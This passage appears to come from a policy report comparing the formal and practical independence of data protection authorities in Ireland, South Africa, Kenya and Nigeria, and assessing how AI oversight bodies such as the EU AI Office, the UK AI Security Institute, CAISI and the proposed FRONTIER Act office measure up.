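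Recusal takes little effort and keeps specialists available, but it works best for cases with one named company. A commissioner who stays out of Meta's cases may still help write guidance on children's accounts, or decide a TikTok case that sets a precedent for Meta. The three Irish commissioners agreed on the terms of Sweeney's recusal among themselves. It would be better for an outside ethics office to set and publish such terms. Doing so would also have prevented the confusion over the dates.

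A single commissioner can't step aside from a case unless the law lets somebody else decide it. Kenya has this problem because its commissioner, Lydia Chelagat Sitienei, comes from the telecoms regulator she may have to inspect.

The other conflict rules depend on officials' interests being published, because nobody can demand recusal over an interest they don't know about. Publication alone doesn't remove a conflict. A register should include share options and continuing obligations to former employers. If a confidentiality agreement would stop a candidate from discussing a regulated firm, the candidate should get a written release before taking office. This rule would have settled the ICCL's question about Sweeney before her first day.

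For a new authority, it seems a sensible minimum to publish staff interests, ban staff from holding shares in individual companies, and require a cooling-off period of a year or two, with staff recusing themselves from matters involving older ties. A lifetime ban on hiring people from industry would go too far, especially for technical staff.

### Law degrees and technical knowledge

Kenya accepts a degree in law, data science or information technology for its Data Commissioner. Sweeney's journalism degrees might not have met that requirement, but the GDPR leaves such details to each member state.

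The leaders of data protection authorities often come from law. South Africa's Act reserves at least one of the five seats on the Information Regulator for someone with experience as a practising lawyer or law professor, but none for a technologist. Germany's current federal commissioner, Moritz Hennemann, and his predecessor, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, are law professors, but Ulrich Kelber, who left the post in 2024, is a computer scientist. Lawyers are better placed to draft decisions that survive an appeal, but they may not notice when a company's engineers give an incomplete answer.

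Accepting a broad range of degrees allows a technical expert to become head but doesn't make that likely. In 2026, Kenya's procedure led to the selection of Sitienei, a telecoms regulator's director of legal services. If the body has a board, the law can, for example, reserve one seat for a lawyer and another for someone who has built or tested large computer systems. At least one member of the selection panel should also understand the technology, because otherwise the panel can't tell an expert from someone who only sounds like one.

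### Pay and staff losses

The right to choose staff does little good if the pay is too low for suitable people to accept. FRA recommended adequate pay to prevent frequent staff turnover, but its interviews don't show how large the pay gap is or how many people leave for industry. Low pay has hampered hiring at South Africa's Regulator. In 2018 the UK's Treasury gave the ICO more freedom over pay for three years so that it could keep its experts.

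Staff turnover especially harms long investigations. If a fifth of an authority's investigators leave each year, a three-year case will on average lose almost half of its original team. The company under investigation can keep the same lawyers throughout, and may hire one of the investigators.

An authority can lose experienced staff even while its headcount grows. The Irish DPC had 27 staff in 2014 and almost 300 in 2026, according to Bracy, but Sweeney said its growth had levelled off while complaints had risen by 50%. Beginners may be replacing experts even when headcount is stable, so an authority should publish how many experienced investigators leave each year and where they go.

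An authority is unlikely to match the salaries of large technology companies, but it can pay its scarcest specialists more than the ordinary public service scale allows. The law should let it set those salaries within its total budget, because a ministry that must approve each exception can decide which experts the authority keeps.

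## Comparing the written rules with what authorities did

Lawmakers copy rules on appointment, tenure, funding and staff because they expect an authority with better rules to act more independently. Testing this requires measuring both the rules and the authorities' conduct in enough countries to compare. Researchers have made the most progress in measuring the rules.

### Turning a statute into a score

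Researchers usually measure regulators' independence with an index. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built one for a 2002 study of 33 regulators in seven European countries, adapting an earlier index of central bank independence. In *The Set Up of Data Protection Authorities as a New Regulatory Approach*, Schütz (2012) suggested this research as a model for studying DPAs, which political scientists had largely ignored.

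Gilardi's index has 21 indicators in five groups: the status of the head, the status of board members, relations with government and parliament, financial and organisational autonomy, and the range of powers. Each indicator scores between 0 and 1, and all count equally. For the term of office there are six possible answers with evenly spaced scores:

| Term of office | Score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
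| Over eight years | 1 | Hungary's authority since 2012 |
| Six to eight years | 0.8 | Kenya, Mexico's INAI, the US Federal Trade Commission |
| Five years | 0.6 | Nigeria, the European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Four years | 0.4 | The GDPR's minimum |
| Under four years, or at the appointer's discretion | 0.2 | Ghana |
| No fixed term | 0 | – |

High scores on this indicator did not stop governments in Hungary, Mexico and the United States from ending terms early.

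The 21 indicators have equal weight, so a change in one also moves the total very little. Extending a term from four years to nine adds 0.6 ÷ 21, or about 0.03. The total can also hide a serious weakness. A statute with full marks on 20 indicators and zero on dismissal would score 20 ÷ 21, or 0.95, even though the president could dismiss the head at any time.

*Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* (2012), by the political scientists Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, instead treated formal independence as a hidden trait and estimated it from how legal protections occur together across 175 agencies worldwide. Two common indicators, the method of appointing the head and the range of powers, were unrelated to that trait. Appointments may still matter, but a law with strong protections elsewhere is no more likely to keep the government out of them, so a drafter can't assume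 that the two go together.

An index of legal rules also doesn't capture informal dependence. Schütz gives the example of Germany's federal data protection commissioner, who took no instructions but whose office was then attached to the interior ministry. Ministry officials often worked in the commissioner's office for a while before returning to the ministry, which ran many of the security policies the commissioner had to assess. Germany has since separated the office from the ministry.

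*Assessing Formal Independence of Data Protection Authorities in a Comparative Perspective* (Schütz, 2012) discussed ways to assess these authorities and presented three country case studies. Scores based on written rules are now less informative within the EU than they were then. *Data Protection Authorities under the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Schütz, 2022) argues that national laws have become so similar that researchers should concentrate on practice, including leadership, funding and styles of enforcement. Under the same regulation, Luxembourg spent €8.87 per resident on its authority in 2019 and Romania spent €0.06.

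### African statutes in four groups

African laws still differ a great deal. Abdulrauf sorted a selection of them, mostly from English-speaking countries, into groups instead of giving them scores.

| Group | What the statute contains | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Most of the GDPR's standards on independence | South Africa |
| Moderate | Many of them, with gaps | Kenya |
| Minimalist | A requirement of independence with little or no detail | Ghana, Mauritius |
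| Extreme | No requirement of independence, or no separate authority | Uganda, Zimbabwe |

The boundaries between the groups depend on judgement. Ghana's Act never mentions independence, which by these definitions should put it in the extreme group, but Abdulrauf reads some independence into the Commission's power to investigate complaints as it considers fair. Ghana also shares a group with Mauritius, although only Ghana lets a minister direct the authority's policy.

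Kenya's rating is also debatable. Abdulrauf's main worry about its Act is the prominent role of the Public Service Commission, which he regards as a key executive body. Someone who gives more weight to that commission's constitutional independence would rate Kenya higher. Abdulrauf does not group Nigeria with the others, but its 2023 Act would probably count as moderate, since it declares the country's data protection commission independent and fixes a five-year term but leaves the president wide powers.

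In a June 2023 count covering 36 countries, Data Protection Africa found 16 authorities that neither sit inside another public body nor take instructions from one. Eleven countries' laws protect the authority's head against undue dismissal, 11 do not, and 14 are unclear. The share of countries with this protection could be between 31% and 69%, depending on how courts read the unclear laws.

Twenty-two laws allow outside or self-generated income, twice as many as clearly protect against dismissal. Another 13 are unclear about such income, and only one clearly doesn't allow it. Allowing it costs a government nothing and may save it money, while protection from dismissal takes away a power the government might want to use. This could explain why clear protection is less common.

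### What researchers found for other regulators

*Shall the law set them free?*, by Hanretty and Koop, tests whether regulators' formal independence predicts their actual independence from politicians. It covers regulators of competition, financial markets, energy, telecoms, medicines, food safety and the environment in 17 West European countries.

Nobody can observe a minister's influence directly, so researchers used two substitutes. Turnover is 1 divided by the average number of years that heads stay in office. If heads stay four years on average, turnover is 0.25. Vulnerability is the percentage of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of the agency's head. If that happened after three of four changes of government, vulnerability is 75%.

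Formal independence was an important predictor of independence in practice. The rule of law also mattered, as did the number of "veto players", the parties or institutions that must agree before a government can act. A coalition partner can stop a minister from punishing a regulator, even if the regulator's statute offers no protection.

The finding supports writing good rules, but the proxy measures of independence would misclassify several DPAs. Hungary's government took office in May 2010 and ended András Jóri's term 19 months later, far outside the six-month window. At the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski's two years as a caretaker would lower turnover and so count as a sign of independence. Turnover may also be low because a head keeps the job for decades by avoiding conflict.

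Earlier researchers disagreed about how much the law matters. Martino Maggetti, in a 2007 study of ten countries, attributed independence to an agency's age, its membership of European networks and the number of veto players. Mark Thatcher, in a 2002 study that Schütz summarises, found that governments in four countries rarely used their most visible powers over regulators, except the power to limit regulators' resources.

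Rules that protect an agency's independence may also lead governments to seek influence through appointments. Ennser-Jedenastik points out in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* that a government that can't control an agency later has a strong incentive to appoint a head who shares its views. Researchers who looked only at dismissals and instructions would then find the agency independent, and would miss the influence the government gained by choosing its head.

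None of this research covers DPAs directly, and it leaves out investigating the government, the task that makes them unusual. The enforcement records of individual authorities are better evidence on that task.

### South Africa's fines on two government departments

South Africa's Information Regulator imposed its first fine on the justice department, which passes on the Regulator's funding. A security breach had shut down the department's computer systems in September 2021. The Regulator investigated on its own initiative and issued an enforcement notice on 9 May 2023 (Information Regulator, *Enforcement Notice Issued to the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development*, 2023).

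The department had failed to renew its licences for antivirus and other security software. It had 31 days to prove that it had renewed them, according to SAnews' *Information Regulator fines Justice Department* (2023). It did not, and on 3 July the Regulator fined it R5 million (then about US$270,000), half the legal maximum. Mail & Guardian's *Information regulator fines justice department R5 million* (2023) confirmed that this was the first fine since the Regulator's powers took effect two years earlier. It is unclear whether the department paid.

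This is good evidence of independence in practice, because the Regulator embarrassed a ministry it depended on. The size of the fine hardly matters, since fining a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another. But the case was fairly safe to pursue, because few politicians would defend an expired antivirus licence and the case did not threaten any policy the government cared about.

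A second case did threaten an established government practice. Every year the Department of Basic Education lets newspapers publish the results of the "matric", the school-leaving examination, under candidates' examination numbers. The Regulator held that the department needed consent from learners or their parents. In November 2024 it ordered the department to promise not to publish that year's results in newspapers, and on 23 December it imposed another R5 million fine for disobeying (Information Regulator, *Infringement Notice with R5 Million Administrative Fine*, 2024).

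The courts did not support the Regulator:

- **January 2025:** A judge struck its urgent application to stop publication off the court's list, a decision the Information Regulator (2025) acknowledged on 8 January. The department also obtained temporary relief from the fine, according to Moonstone's *DBE gets temporary relief from R5m fine*.
- **12 December 2025:** The High Court in Pretoria set aside both the order and the fine. It made the Regulator pay the department's legal costs, as the law firm Michalsons reports.
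- **31 December 2025:** The Regulator applied for permission to appeal, as it announced in Information Regulator's *The Regulator Files an Application to Appeal the Judgment* (2025).

The Regulator argued that classmates could work out each other's results from the order in which they sat. Judge Omphemetse Mooki called this "fanciful" and found no evidence for it, according to Moonstone's *Matric results*.

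The Regulator acted independently here, but the court found that it was wrong. A count of decisions against the government would not show whether those decisions were correct. The department responded acceptably by going to court, which had to give public reasons, and there is no sign that anyone tried to remove the Regulator's members or cut its budget over the case. The costs order still hurts an authority with only R1.9 million a year for legal services, and may make it more cautious about challenging a department again.

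The Regulator has relied more on orders than on large fines when dealing with companies. In 2024, for example, it ordered WhatsApp to make its privacy policy comply with South African law.

### Kenya, Worldcoin and the national digital ID

Kenya's best-known case concerned Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises and gave them cryptocurrency in return. The Data Commissioner's office had registered the company behind it, Tools for Humanity, but told it in May 2023 to stop collecting scans. The company continued until August, when the interior minister suspended its activities. The Commissioner then went to court to have the data preserved.

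Civil society groups brought a separate case. In May 2025 the High Court found that the company had collected the scans without properly assessing the risks or getting valid consent, since it had in effect paid people to agree. The court gave it seven days to delete the data, under the Commissioner's supervision.

The Commissioner's order of May 2023 shows some independence, because she issued it more than two months before the minister acted, but it had little effect. From August she and the government were on the same side, so the rest of the case is a weak test of whether she would resist the government. Her powers against large companies were also limited, because Kenyan law caps a fine at KSh 5 million (about US$39,000) or 1% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is *lower*.

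The national digital ID, Huduma Namba, is a better test because it was a government priority. The government began issuing cards in late 2020, just as Immaculate Kassait took office as Data Commissioner. In October 2021 the High Court declared the rollout unlawful because the state had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the 2019 Act requires before risky processing. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, and the law professor Yash Pal Ghai brought the case, and the Commissioner took part only as an interested party.

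In December 2023 the High Court suspended the successor scheme, Maisha Namba, after the Katiba Institute brought another case about the missing assessment. The court lifted the suspension in February 2024.

In both schemes, private litigants asked the court to enforce a duty that the Commissioner was responsible for enforcing. During the first, her office was only months old and had hardly any staff or money, which could explain why she didn't enforce the duty herself. That explanation is weaker for the second. She may have pressed the ministry privately, but outsiders can't tell how hard. Kenya's record suggests that letting citizens go to court themselves can protect people even when the authority does not act.

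### Nigeria's penalty and settlement with Meta

In February 2025 the Nigeria Data Protection Commission fined Meta US$32.8 million and ordered it to change several practices, including advertising based on people's behaviour without their consent. Meta challenged the decision in the Federal High Court in Abuja, and the two sides settled in October. Nigeria's competition regulator had separately fined Meta US$220 million in 2024, and a tribunal upheld that fine in April 2025.

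It is unclear how much of the US$32.8 million fine Meta paid. The fine was worth roughly ₦45 billion at the exchange rates of the time. The highest published estimate of the Commission's total fees and fines, from February 2026, was ₦7.2 billion. So either Meta had not paid in full by then, or the money went somewhere the estimate doesn't cover. The programme Meta agreed to support in the settlement may have replaced part of the payment.

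Fining Meta took some courage, because the company can afford years of litigation. But the fine is little evidence of independence from Nigeria's government, which lost nothing by it. The smaller fine on Fidelity Bank, a Nigerian company with influence at home, may be better evidence.

There is less evidence that the Commission enforces the law against the state. In 2024 it opened an investigation after reports that websites were selling information from the national identity database. There is no public record of a penalty against the agency that runs the database, or of whether the Commission cleared the agency or avoided a conflict with it.

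### Ireland's fines and the European board

Ireland's DPC has imposed by far the largest fines of the four, over €4 billion in total. Its decisions as lead authority apply across the EU, so other countries' authorities can object to its drafts. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board can overrule the DPC with a binding decision, which normally requires a two-thirds majority, as Schütz explains.

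Because the board publishes its decisions, anyone can compare what the DPC proposed with what it had to impose:

| Decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, January 2023 | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Meta's data transfers to the US, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

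The DPC's draft fines totalled at most €109 million and the final fines €1.8 billion, more than 16 times as much. This doesn't prove that the DPC was protecting Meta, which owns all these services. In January 2023 the board had also disagreed with the DPC about the law, and found breaches that the DPC had not. The DPC argued that fining Meta for the transfers would be disproportionate, because it was already ordering the company to stop them. An honest regulator could hold these views. But each time the DPC took the position more favourable to Meta, a company that matters to the Irish economy.

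More recent decisions look better for the DPC. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other authority objected to either draft. The DPC may have changed its own view or learned what the others would accept.

The other common criticism was delay. The privacy group noyb filed the complaints behind the Facebook and Instagram decisions on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, and waited more than four and a half years for a result.

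The board also limited the DPC's independence. In 2022 it told the DPC to open a new, wider investigation into Meta's services. The DPC asked the EU's General Court to annul that instruction, and lost in January 2025. The judges accepted that authorities that jointly enforce a law can correct each other. Although a majority of fellow regulators can be mistaken, their instruction is easier to defend than a minister's because they don't answer to the Irish government and Meta can't offer most of them jobs or investment.

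By the start of 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had collected about €20 million, or 0.5% of the fines it had imposed. This is because companies don't have to pay until an Irish court has confirmed the fine and any appeal is over. WhatsApp was still fighting its 2021 fine in 2026. A company that expects a long delay has a reason to appeal even a decision it thinks is right.

The DPC has also acted against its own government. In June 2025 it fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000, over half the maximum for a public body, for using facial matching in applications for the Public Services Card without a valid legal basis. It ordered the department to find a legal basis within nine months or stop, and the department appealed. The order threatened a working government system used by millions of people, so enforcement was politically more demanding than in South Africa's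 antivirus case.

### The four records side by side

| | South Africa | Kenya | Nigeria | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | National Assembly chooses, President appoints | Public Service Commission, President and National Assembly | President, on the minister's recommendation | Government, after an open competition |
| Tenure | Up to five years, renewable; Assembly decides on removal | Six years, once; minister receives removal recommendation | Five years, renewable once; removal rules unclear | Five years for the latest appointee; GDPR limits dismissal |
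| Money | Parliament, through the justice department | Treasury, through the ICT ministry; small fees | Fees, fines and a start-up grant | State budget |
| Strongest act against the state | R5 million fine on the justice department, 2023 | No comparable penalty on record | Investigation into sales of identity data, 2024 | €550,000 fine and order over facial matching, 2025 |
| Strongest act against a firm | Order to WhatsApp, 2024 | Order to Worldcoin to stop, 2023 | US$32.8 million fine on Meta, 2025, later settled | €1.2 billion fine on Meta, 2023, at the board's insistence |
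| Known interference | None proven | None proven; late payments | None proven | None proven; dispute over a former lobbyist's appointment |

Among the three African countries, the authority with the best statute has the strongest record against the state, as one would expect if the rules work. Ireland doesn't fit a simple version of this theory, because its government chooses the commissioners without a vote in parliament, yet the DPC has fined a government department. Either the other protections in the GDPR make up for the appointment rule, or something outside the statute keeps the DPC independent.

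Strong courts and divided parliaments may well help explain how independently an authority acts. In both South Africa and Ireland, judges regularly rule against the government and no single party now has a majority in parliament. Hanretty and Koop found both conditions important for other regulators. But countries with these conditions are also more likely to pass a good statute, so comparing countries can't separate the effect of the statute from the effect of the conditions themselves.

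More cases from the same few countries won't solve this. If a statute has just six features, each present or absent, there are 64 combinations, and four countries can cover at most four of them. Comparing one country before and after a reform is better, but several things usually change together. For example, Nigeria's Commission imposed its biggest fine after it got a statute, but also after three years of hiring and training.

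Governments also pass data protection laws for different reasons. Abdulrauf notes that the EU's influence pushed many African countries to adopt them. The European Commission allows free transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it considers adequate, which gives governments a commercial reason to seek its approval. The Privacy Laws & Business essay *Should the EU's adequacy criteria for international data transfers be changed?* argues that the Commission puts formal independence ahead of independence in practice when it makes these decisions. If that is right, a government can gain by writing good rules it doesn't intend to follow, and the link between rules and conduct will be weaker in countries where this happens.

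### How much silence reveals

The data protection authorities in Kenya and Nigeria have not penalised ministries. The ministries may have obeyed the law, or the authorities may have warned them privately, lacked staff or been afraid to act. Finding no penalties is weaker evidence about an authority's independence than finding one. Suppose that over five years an independent authority has a 60% chance of penalising a ministry and a timid one has a 10% chance, and that an observer initially thinks either type equally likely. A penalty would raise the observer's estimate that the authority is independent from 50% to about 86%, while five years without one would lower it to about 31%.

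| What happens in five years | Chance that the authority is independent |
|---|---|
| It penalises a ministry | 86% |
| It does not | 31% |
| It does not, in a country where ministries mostly obey the law | 47% |

The last row covers a case in which ministries behave well, so the independent authority's chance of finding something to penalise falls from 60% to 20%. An observer who sees no penalties then learns almost nothing about whether the authority is independent. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever an independent authority may also have good reasons not to act.

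Authorities could make their silence easier to interpret by publishing how many complaints they receive about public bodies, how many they investigate, how long investigations take and why they close cases. An authority that received 500 complaints about ministries and closed them all without giving reasons would be much more worrying than one that received five.

Fines also need a common scale. Kenya's cap made a large penalty impossible, so comparing its fines with Ireland's in euros would mostly measure how large a fine each country's law allows. It is fairer to compare fines as a share of the legal maximum and by the political risk the authority took in imposing them. A small fine on the ministry that funds the authority can therefore be stronger evidence of independence than a huge fine on a foreign company.

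### Which design features have case evidence behind them

| Design feature | Evidence from cases | What still rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that keep a body working when seats are empty | Mexico's INAI and the US privacy board both lost their quorum | That deputies or deadlines would have kept them going |
| Review by fellow regulators | The board raised four Irish fines more than sixteenfold | That it would work without EU law behind it |
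| Outside court that protects tenure | Hungary lost its case, but Jóri did not get his job back | That the judgment deterred other governments |
| The public's right to sue | Litigants stopped Kenya's first digital ID rollout | That groups will have the money to sue each time |
| Direct payment on fixed dates | Kenya's authority received its money late | That late payment softened any decision |
| Ban on instructions and separate staff | EU judges found a risk in Germany and Austria | That anyone distorted a decision |
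| Appointment by parliament | South Africa's record fits, Ireland's does not | That it produces bolder heads |
| Cooling-off periods | None in these cases | That they change decisions, and not only appearances |
| Single long term | None in its favour | That heads act more boldly when they can't be reappointed |

The evidence is strongest for review by fellow regulators, because the Irish drafts show what would have happened without it. For the other features, the cases mostly show what went wrong without them, so readers have to infer that they would have helped.

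The record gives the least support to the single long term. Kenya had the strictest rule of the four against reappointment, yet its first Data Commissioner served almost her whole term without imposing a known penalty on a ministry. She had no second term to protect, but her office still depended on the ICT ministry for money. Barring reappointment may do little for a regulator's independence while a ministry still funds its office.

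## How today's AI oversight bodies measure up

Most AI oversight bodies have less formal independence than Kenya's Data Commissioner, and some were not created by statute. Governments usually set them up in a hurry, inside a ministry, to test models or give advice. A testing team can do useful work under a minister. The arrangement becomes riskier once a legislature gives the team power over developers, because a minister who can instruct the team can use that power to protect a favoured company or punish a disliked one.

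### The European AI Office

The European Commission alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025 these developers have had to document their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

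The Commission does this work through its AI Office, which the Act defines as a "function" of the Commission. In practice, the Office is a directorate in the Commission's digital department. The Commission appoints the Office's director and can move them to another job, as it can any senior official. It also funds the Office from the EU budget, hires the staff under its general rules and takes the final decision on fines. The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some of them promote AI research and adoption.

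The AI Office is strongly protected from national governments. The EU treaties require the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbid its members to take instructions from any government, so a French minister can't order the Office to go easy on a French developer. But the treaties don't protect the Office from the Commission's own interests. The Commission wants a successful European AI industry, and the Office is supposed to help build one as well as enforce the rules. Nigeria's NITDA had a similar mix of promotion and enforcement when it was responsible for data protection.

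The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy. In September 2025, according to press reports, its trade commissioner held up a competition fine on Google during tariff talks with the United States. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so the objection seems to have affected only the timing, but a separate agency would not have had a trade commissioner to consult.

The AI Act protects the independence of the AI Office's outside advisers better than that of the Office itself. Members of the scientific panel, who can alert the Office to dangerous models, may "neither seek nor take instructions", the same rule that the GDPR applies to data protection authorities.

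### National authorities under Article 70

National authorities oversee most other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one authority that inspects systems on the market and at least one that oversees the bodies that certify them.

| | GDPR, for DPAs | AI Act Article 70, for national AI authorities |
|---|---|---|
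| Standard | "Complete independence" | "Independently, impartially and without bias" |
| Instructions | Members may neither seek nor take them | No express ban |
| Head's term and dismissal | At least four years; dismissal only on narrow grounds | No rule |
| Budget | Separate and public | No rule on a separate budget |
| Resources | Whatever the authority needs to work effectively | "Adequate"; the state reassesses needs every year and reports to the Commission every two years |
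| Staff | The authority chooses its own | Enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights |

Article 70 is better on expertise and on reporting about resources, two points on which DPAs complained to FRA. It is much weaker on independence. In the German case, the EU's highest court relied heavily on the word "complete" when it ruled out indirect influence, and Article 70 doesn't contain that word. A government could therefore argue that an agency under a minister complies as long as nobody interferes in its cases, and the Court has not yet decided whether that is right.

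Some governments have given AI oversight to bodies with close ties to ministers. Italy's 2025 AI law gives the main roles to its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency, and the prime minister can appoint and dismiss the head of the cybersecurity agency. Spain attached its AI agency to the digital ministry, and a junior minister chairs the agency's governing council.

The Act requires more independence where the state is most likely to misuse AI. For certain high-risk systems in policing, migration, justice and elections, a member state must assign oversight to either a DPA or another authority that meets the independence conditions for DPAs that supervise the police. In an early 2026 draft law, Germany's cabinet tried to meet this requirement by creating an independent chamber inside the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy. The chamber would need its own staff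 to avoid the problem the Court found in Austria.

Governments have gained some time to improve these arrangements. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes enforcement as divided between the AI Office, the Commission and national institutions, and reports that Regulation 2026/1744 changed the schedule for several duties on high-risk systems. The Commission's November 2025 proposal allowed delays until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission also proposed giving the AI Office sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That would make enforcement more consistent but move cases away from any national authority with stronger protection than the Office.

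### DPAs as AI authorities

If a government makes its data protection authority the AI authority, the AI authority already has the GDPR's safeguards. The European Data Protection Board recommended this in July 2024 for most high-risk uses, and asked for more staff and money. The Board's members would gain powers if governments followed its advice, but the legal argument is sound because a commissioner who must be independent on data protection can't easily take orders about AI.

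For the EU's own institutions, the AI Act itself gave the task to the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose head is still a caretaker.

The Netherlands funded algorithm supervision early, making its data protection authority (DPA) the coordinator in 2023 with €1 million that year and a planned rise to €3.6 million by 2026. This funding predates the AI Act's main duties, so it doesn't show that the authority can afford those too. Luxembourg's government proposed a bill that would make its DPA the main national AI authority, while Germany's cabinet preferred the Federal Network Agency.

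Giving an authority an extra task without enough money can harm its existing work, as officials told FRA about the EU's border databases. If the AI work has its own budget line, parliament can see whether it is taking money from privacy cases. But a ministry can then cut that line alone after an unwelcome AI decision, without appearing to touch data protection.

### The British and American testing institutes

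The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, making it one of the best-equipped bodies of its kind.

The UK's AI Security Institute has no basis in statute. Ministers created it inside the technology department in 2023, then changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and narrowed its remit in February 2025, all without a vote in Parliament. When the government abolished the technology department in July 2026, no law determined where the institute should go or how much money it should keep. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. Her dual role lets the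 institute take its findings directly to the prime minister, but leaves it badly placed to criticise what the government does with them.

The institute also depends on developers for access to their models. It has no legal power to demand this access, so companies give it voluntarily and can withdraw it, which creates the same weakness as voluntary funding.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and told it to test American companies' models and to protect those companies from burdensome foreign regulation. Congress had allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, a small fraction of the British budget.

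*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes CAISI as sidelined and short of money and talent. It also mentions that two senior figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, left in 2026. Much of CAISI's testing is secret. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* proposes that CAISI publish some evaluations alongside its classified ones. This would help outsiders judge CAISI's independence as well as the models, since they can't tell whether a classified report was ignored or never written.

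### California and New York

American states have gone further than the federal government, which by August 2026 had no comprehensive AI statute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The governor appoints the office's director with the state Senate's approval and can dismiss them. The office only receives reports, while the attorney general penalises violations with fines of up to $1 million each.

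New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services. The governor appoints the department's head with the state Senate's consent. The department already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, and the amended Act lets it charge large AI developers in the same way. The office can therefore hire without waiting for an annual grant, but its funding will come from very few companies. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

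Neither of the new reporting systems has much formal independence, but voters in both states elect the attorney general, so a governor who wants to protect a developer can't dismiss the person who decides whether to sue. An elected attorney general could still face pressure from political funds that oppose them. One such fund, backed by technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, raised more than $100 million and campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

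### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

The three African countries have plans for AI oversight but no established AI regulator. Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025, and a 2026 Senate bill would create an AI commissioner. In November 2026, Kihaki reported in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* that the government had no dedicated AI budget, which raised doubts about its readiness to regulate the technology before the 2027 general election.

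Kenya has no budget line for AI, but ministries can pay for it out of their ordinary budgets. Nobody can see how much, if anything, they spend this way, and a new commissioner would have to negotiate a budget from zero. The Data Commissioner needed about three years to reach a workable budget, so an AI commissioner who started the same way in 2027 would not have one until after the election.

Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would give NITDA a leading role in regulating AI, an arrangement the country has already abandoned for data protection. NITDA does have one advantage over a new agency. It is funded partly by a 1% levy on the pre-tax profits of larger telecoms, technology and financial companies, so it would not depend entirely on a yearly budget vote.

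South Africa published a draft AI policy in April 2026 that proposed several new institutions, including a regulatory authority. The communications minister withdrew it within weeks, after readers found that some of the works it cited did not exist. Until a new policy appears, the Information Regulator has the clearest claim to oversee AI, because the data protection act already restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. It would have to do so with the same small legal budget.

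### The FRONTIER Act

In the US Congress, the main bill on advanced AI developers is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports, and assessments by private verification organisations. The government would license these organisations, and the largest developers would hire them.

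The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. Under the bill's list of definitions, this official "shall be appointed by the Secretary". Congress normally requires the president to nominate an under secretary of commerce and the Senate to confirm them, but here one cabinet member would choose alone. The bill sets no term. According to the LessWrong essay, it also has no section establishing the office, no authorised funding, no special hiring powers and very little power to charge fees.

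The July bill doesn't mention CAISI, but Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, from June, would have given it a statutory basis, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and the right to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still criticized the June draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

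The bill would also give the Under Secretary only 180 days to write the rules on safety frameworks, licensing verifiers and which changes to a model count as substantial. A secretary acting alone might appoint somebody in a week, whereas Kenya took more than three months to get from advertising its post to parliament's approval. However quickly the appointment is made, the new office would have to find staff while writing its most important rules. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which companies the bill covers but not lower them, so pressure from industry could shrink the office's reach and only a new law could restore it.

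The strongest power would belong to the Secretary of Commerce personally. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for up to 90, renewable with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

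The bill's lack of a clause protecting the Under Secretary from dismissal matters less than it seems, because such a clause would probably not survive after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress can still use other safeguards, and the bill contains two good ones. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a president who controlled both the Commerce and Justice departments could not stop all enforcement. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report each year on whether the private verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Congress could extend that report to cover the Under Secretary's office by adding one sentence to the bill.

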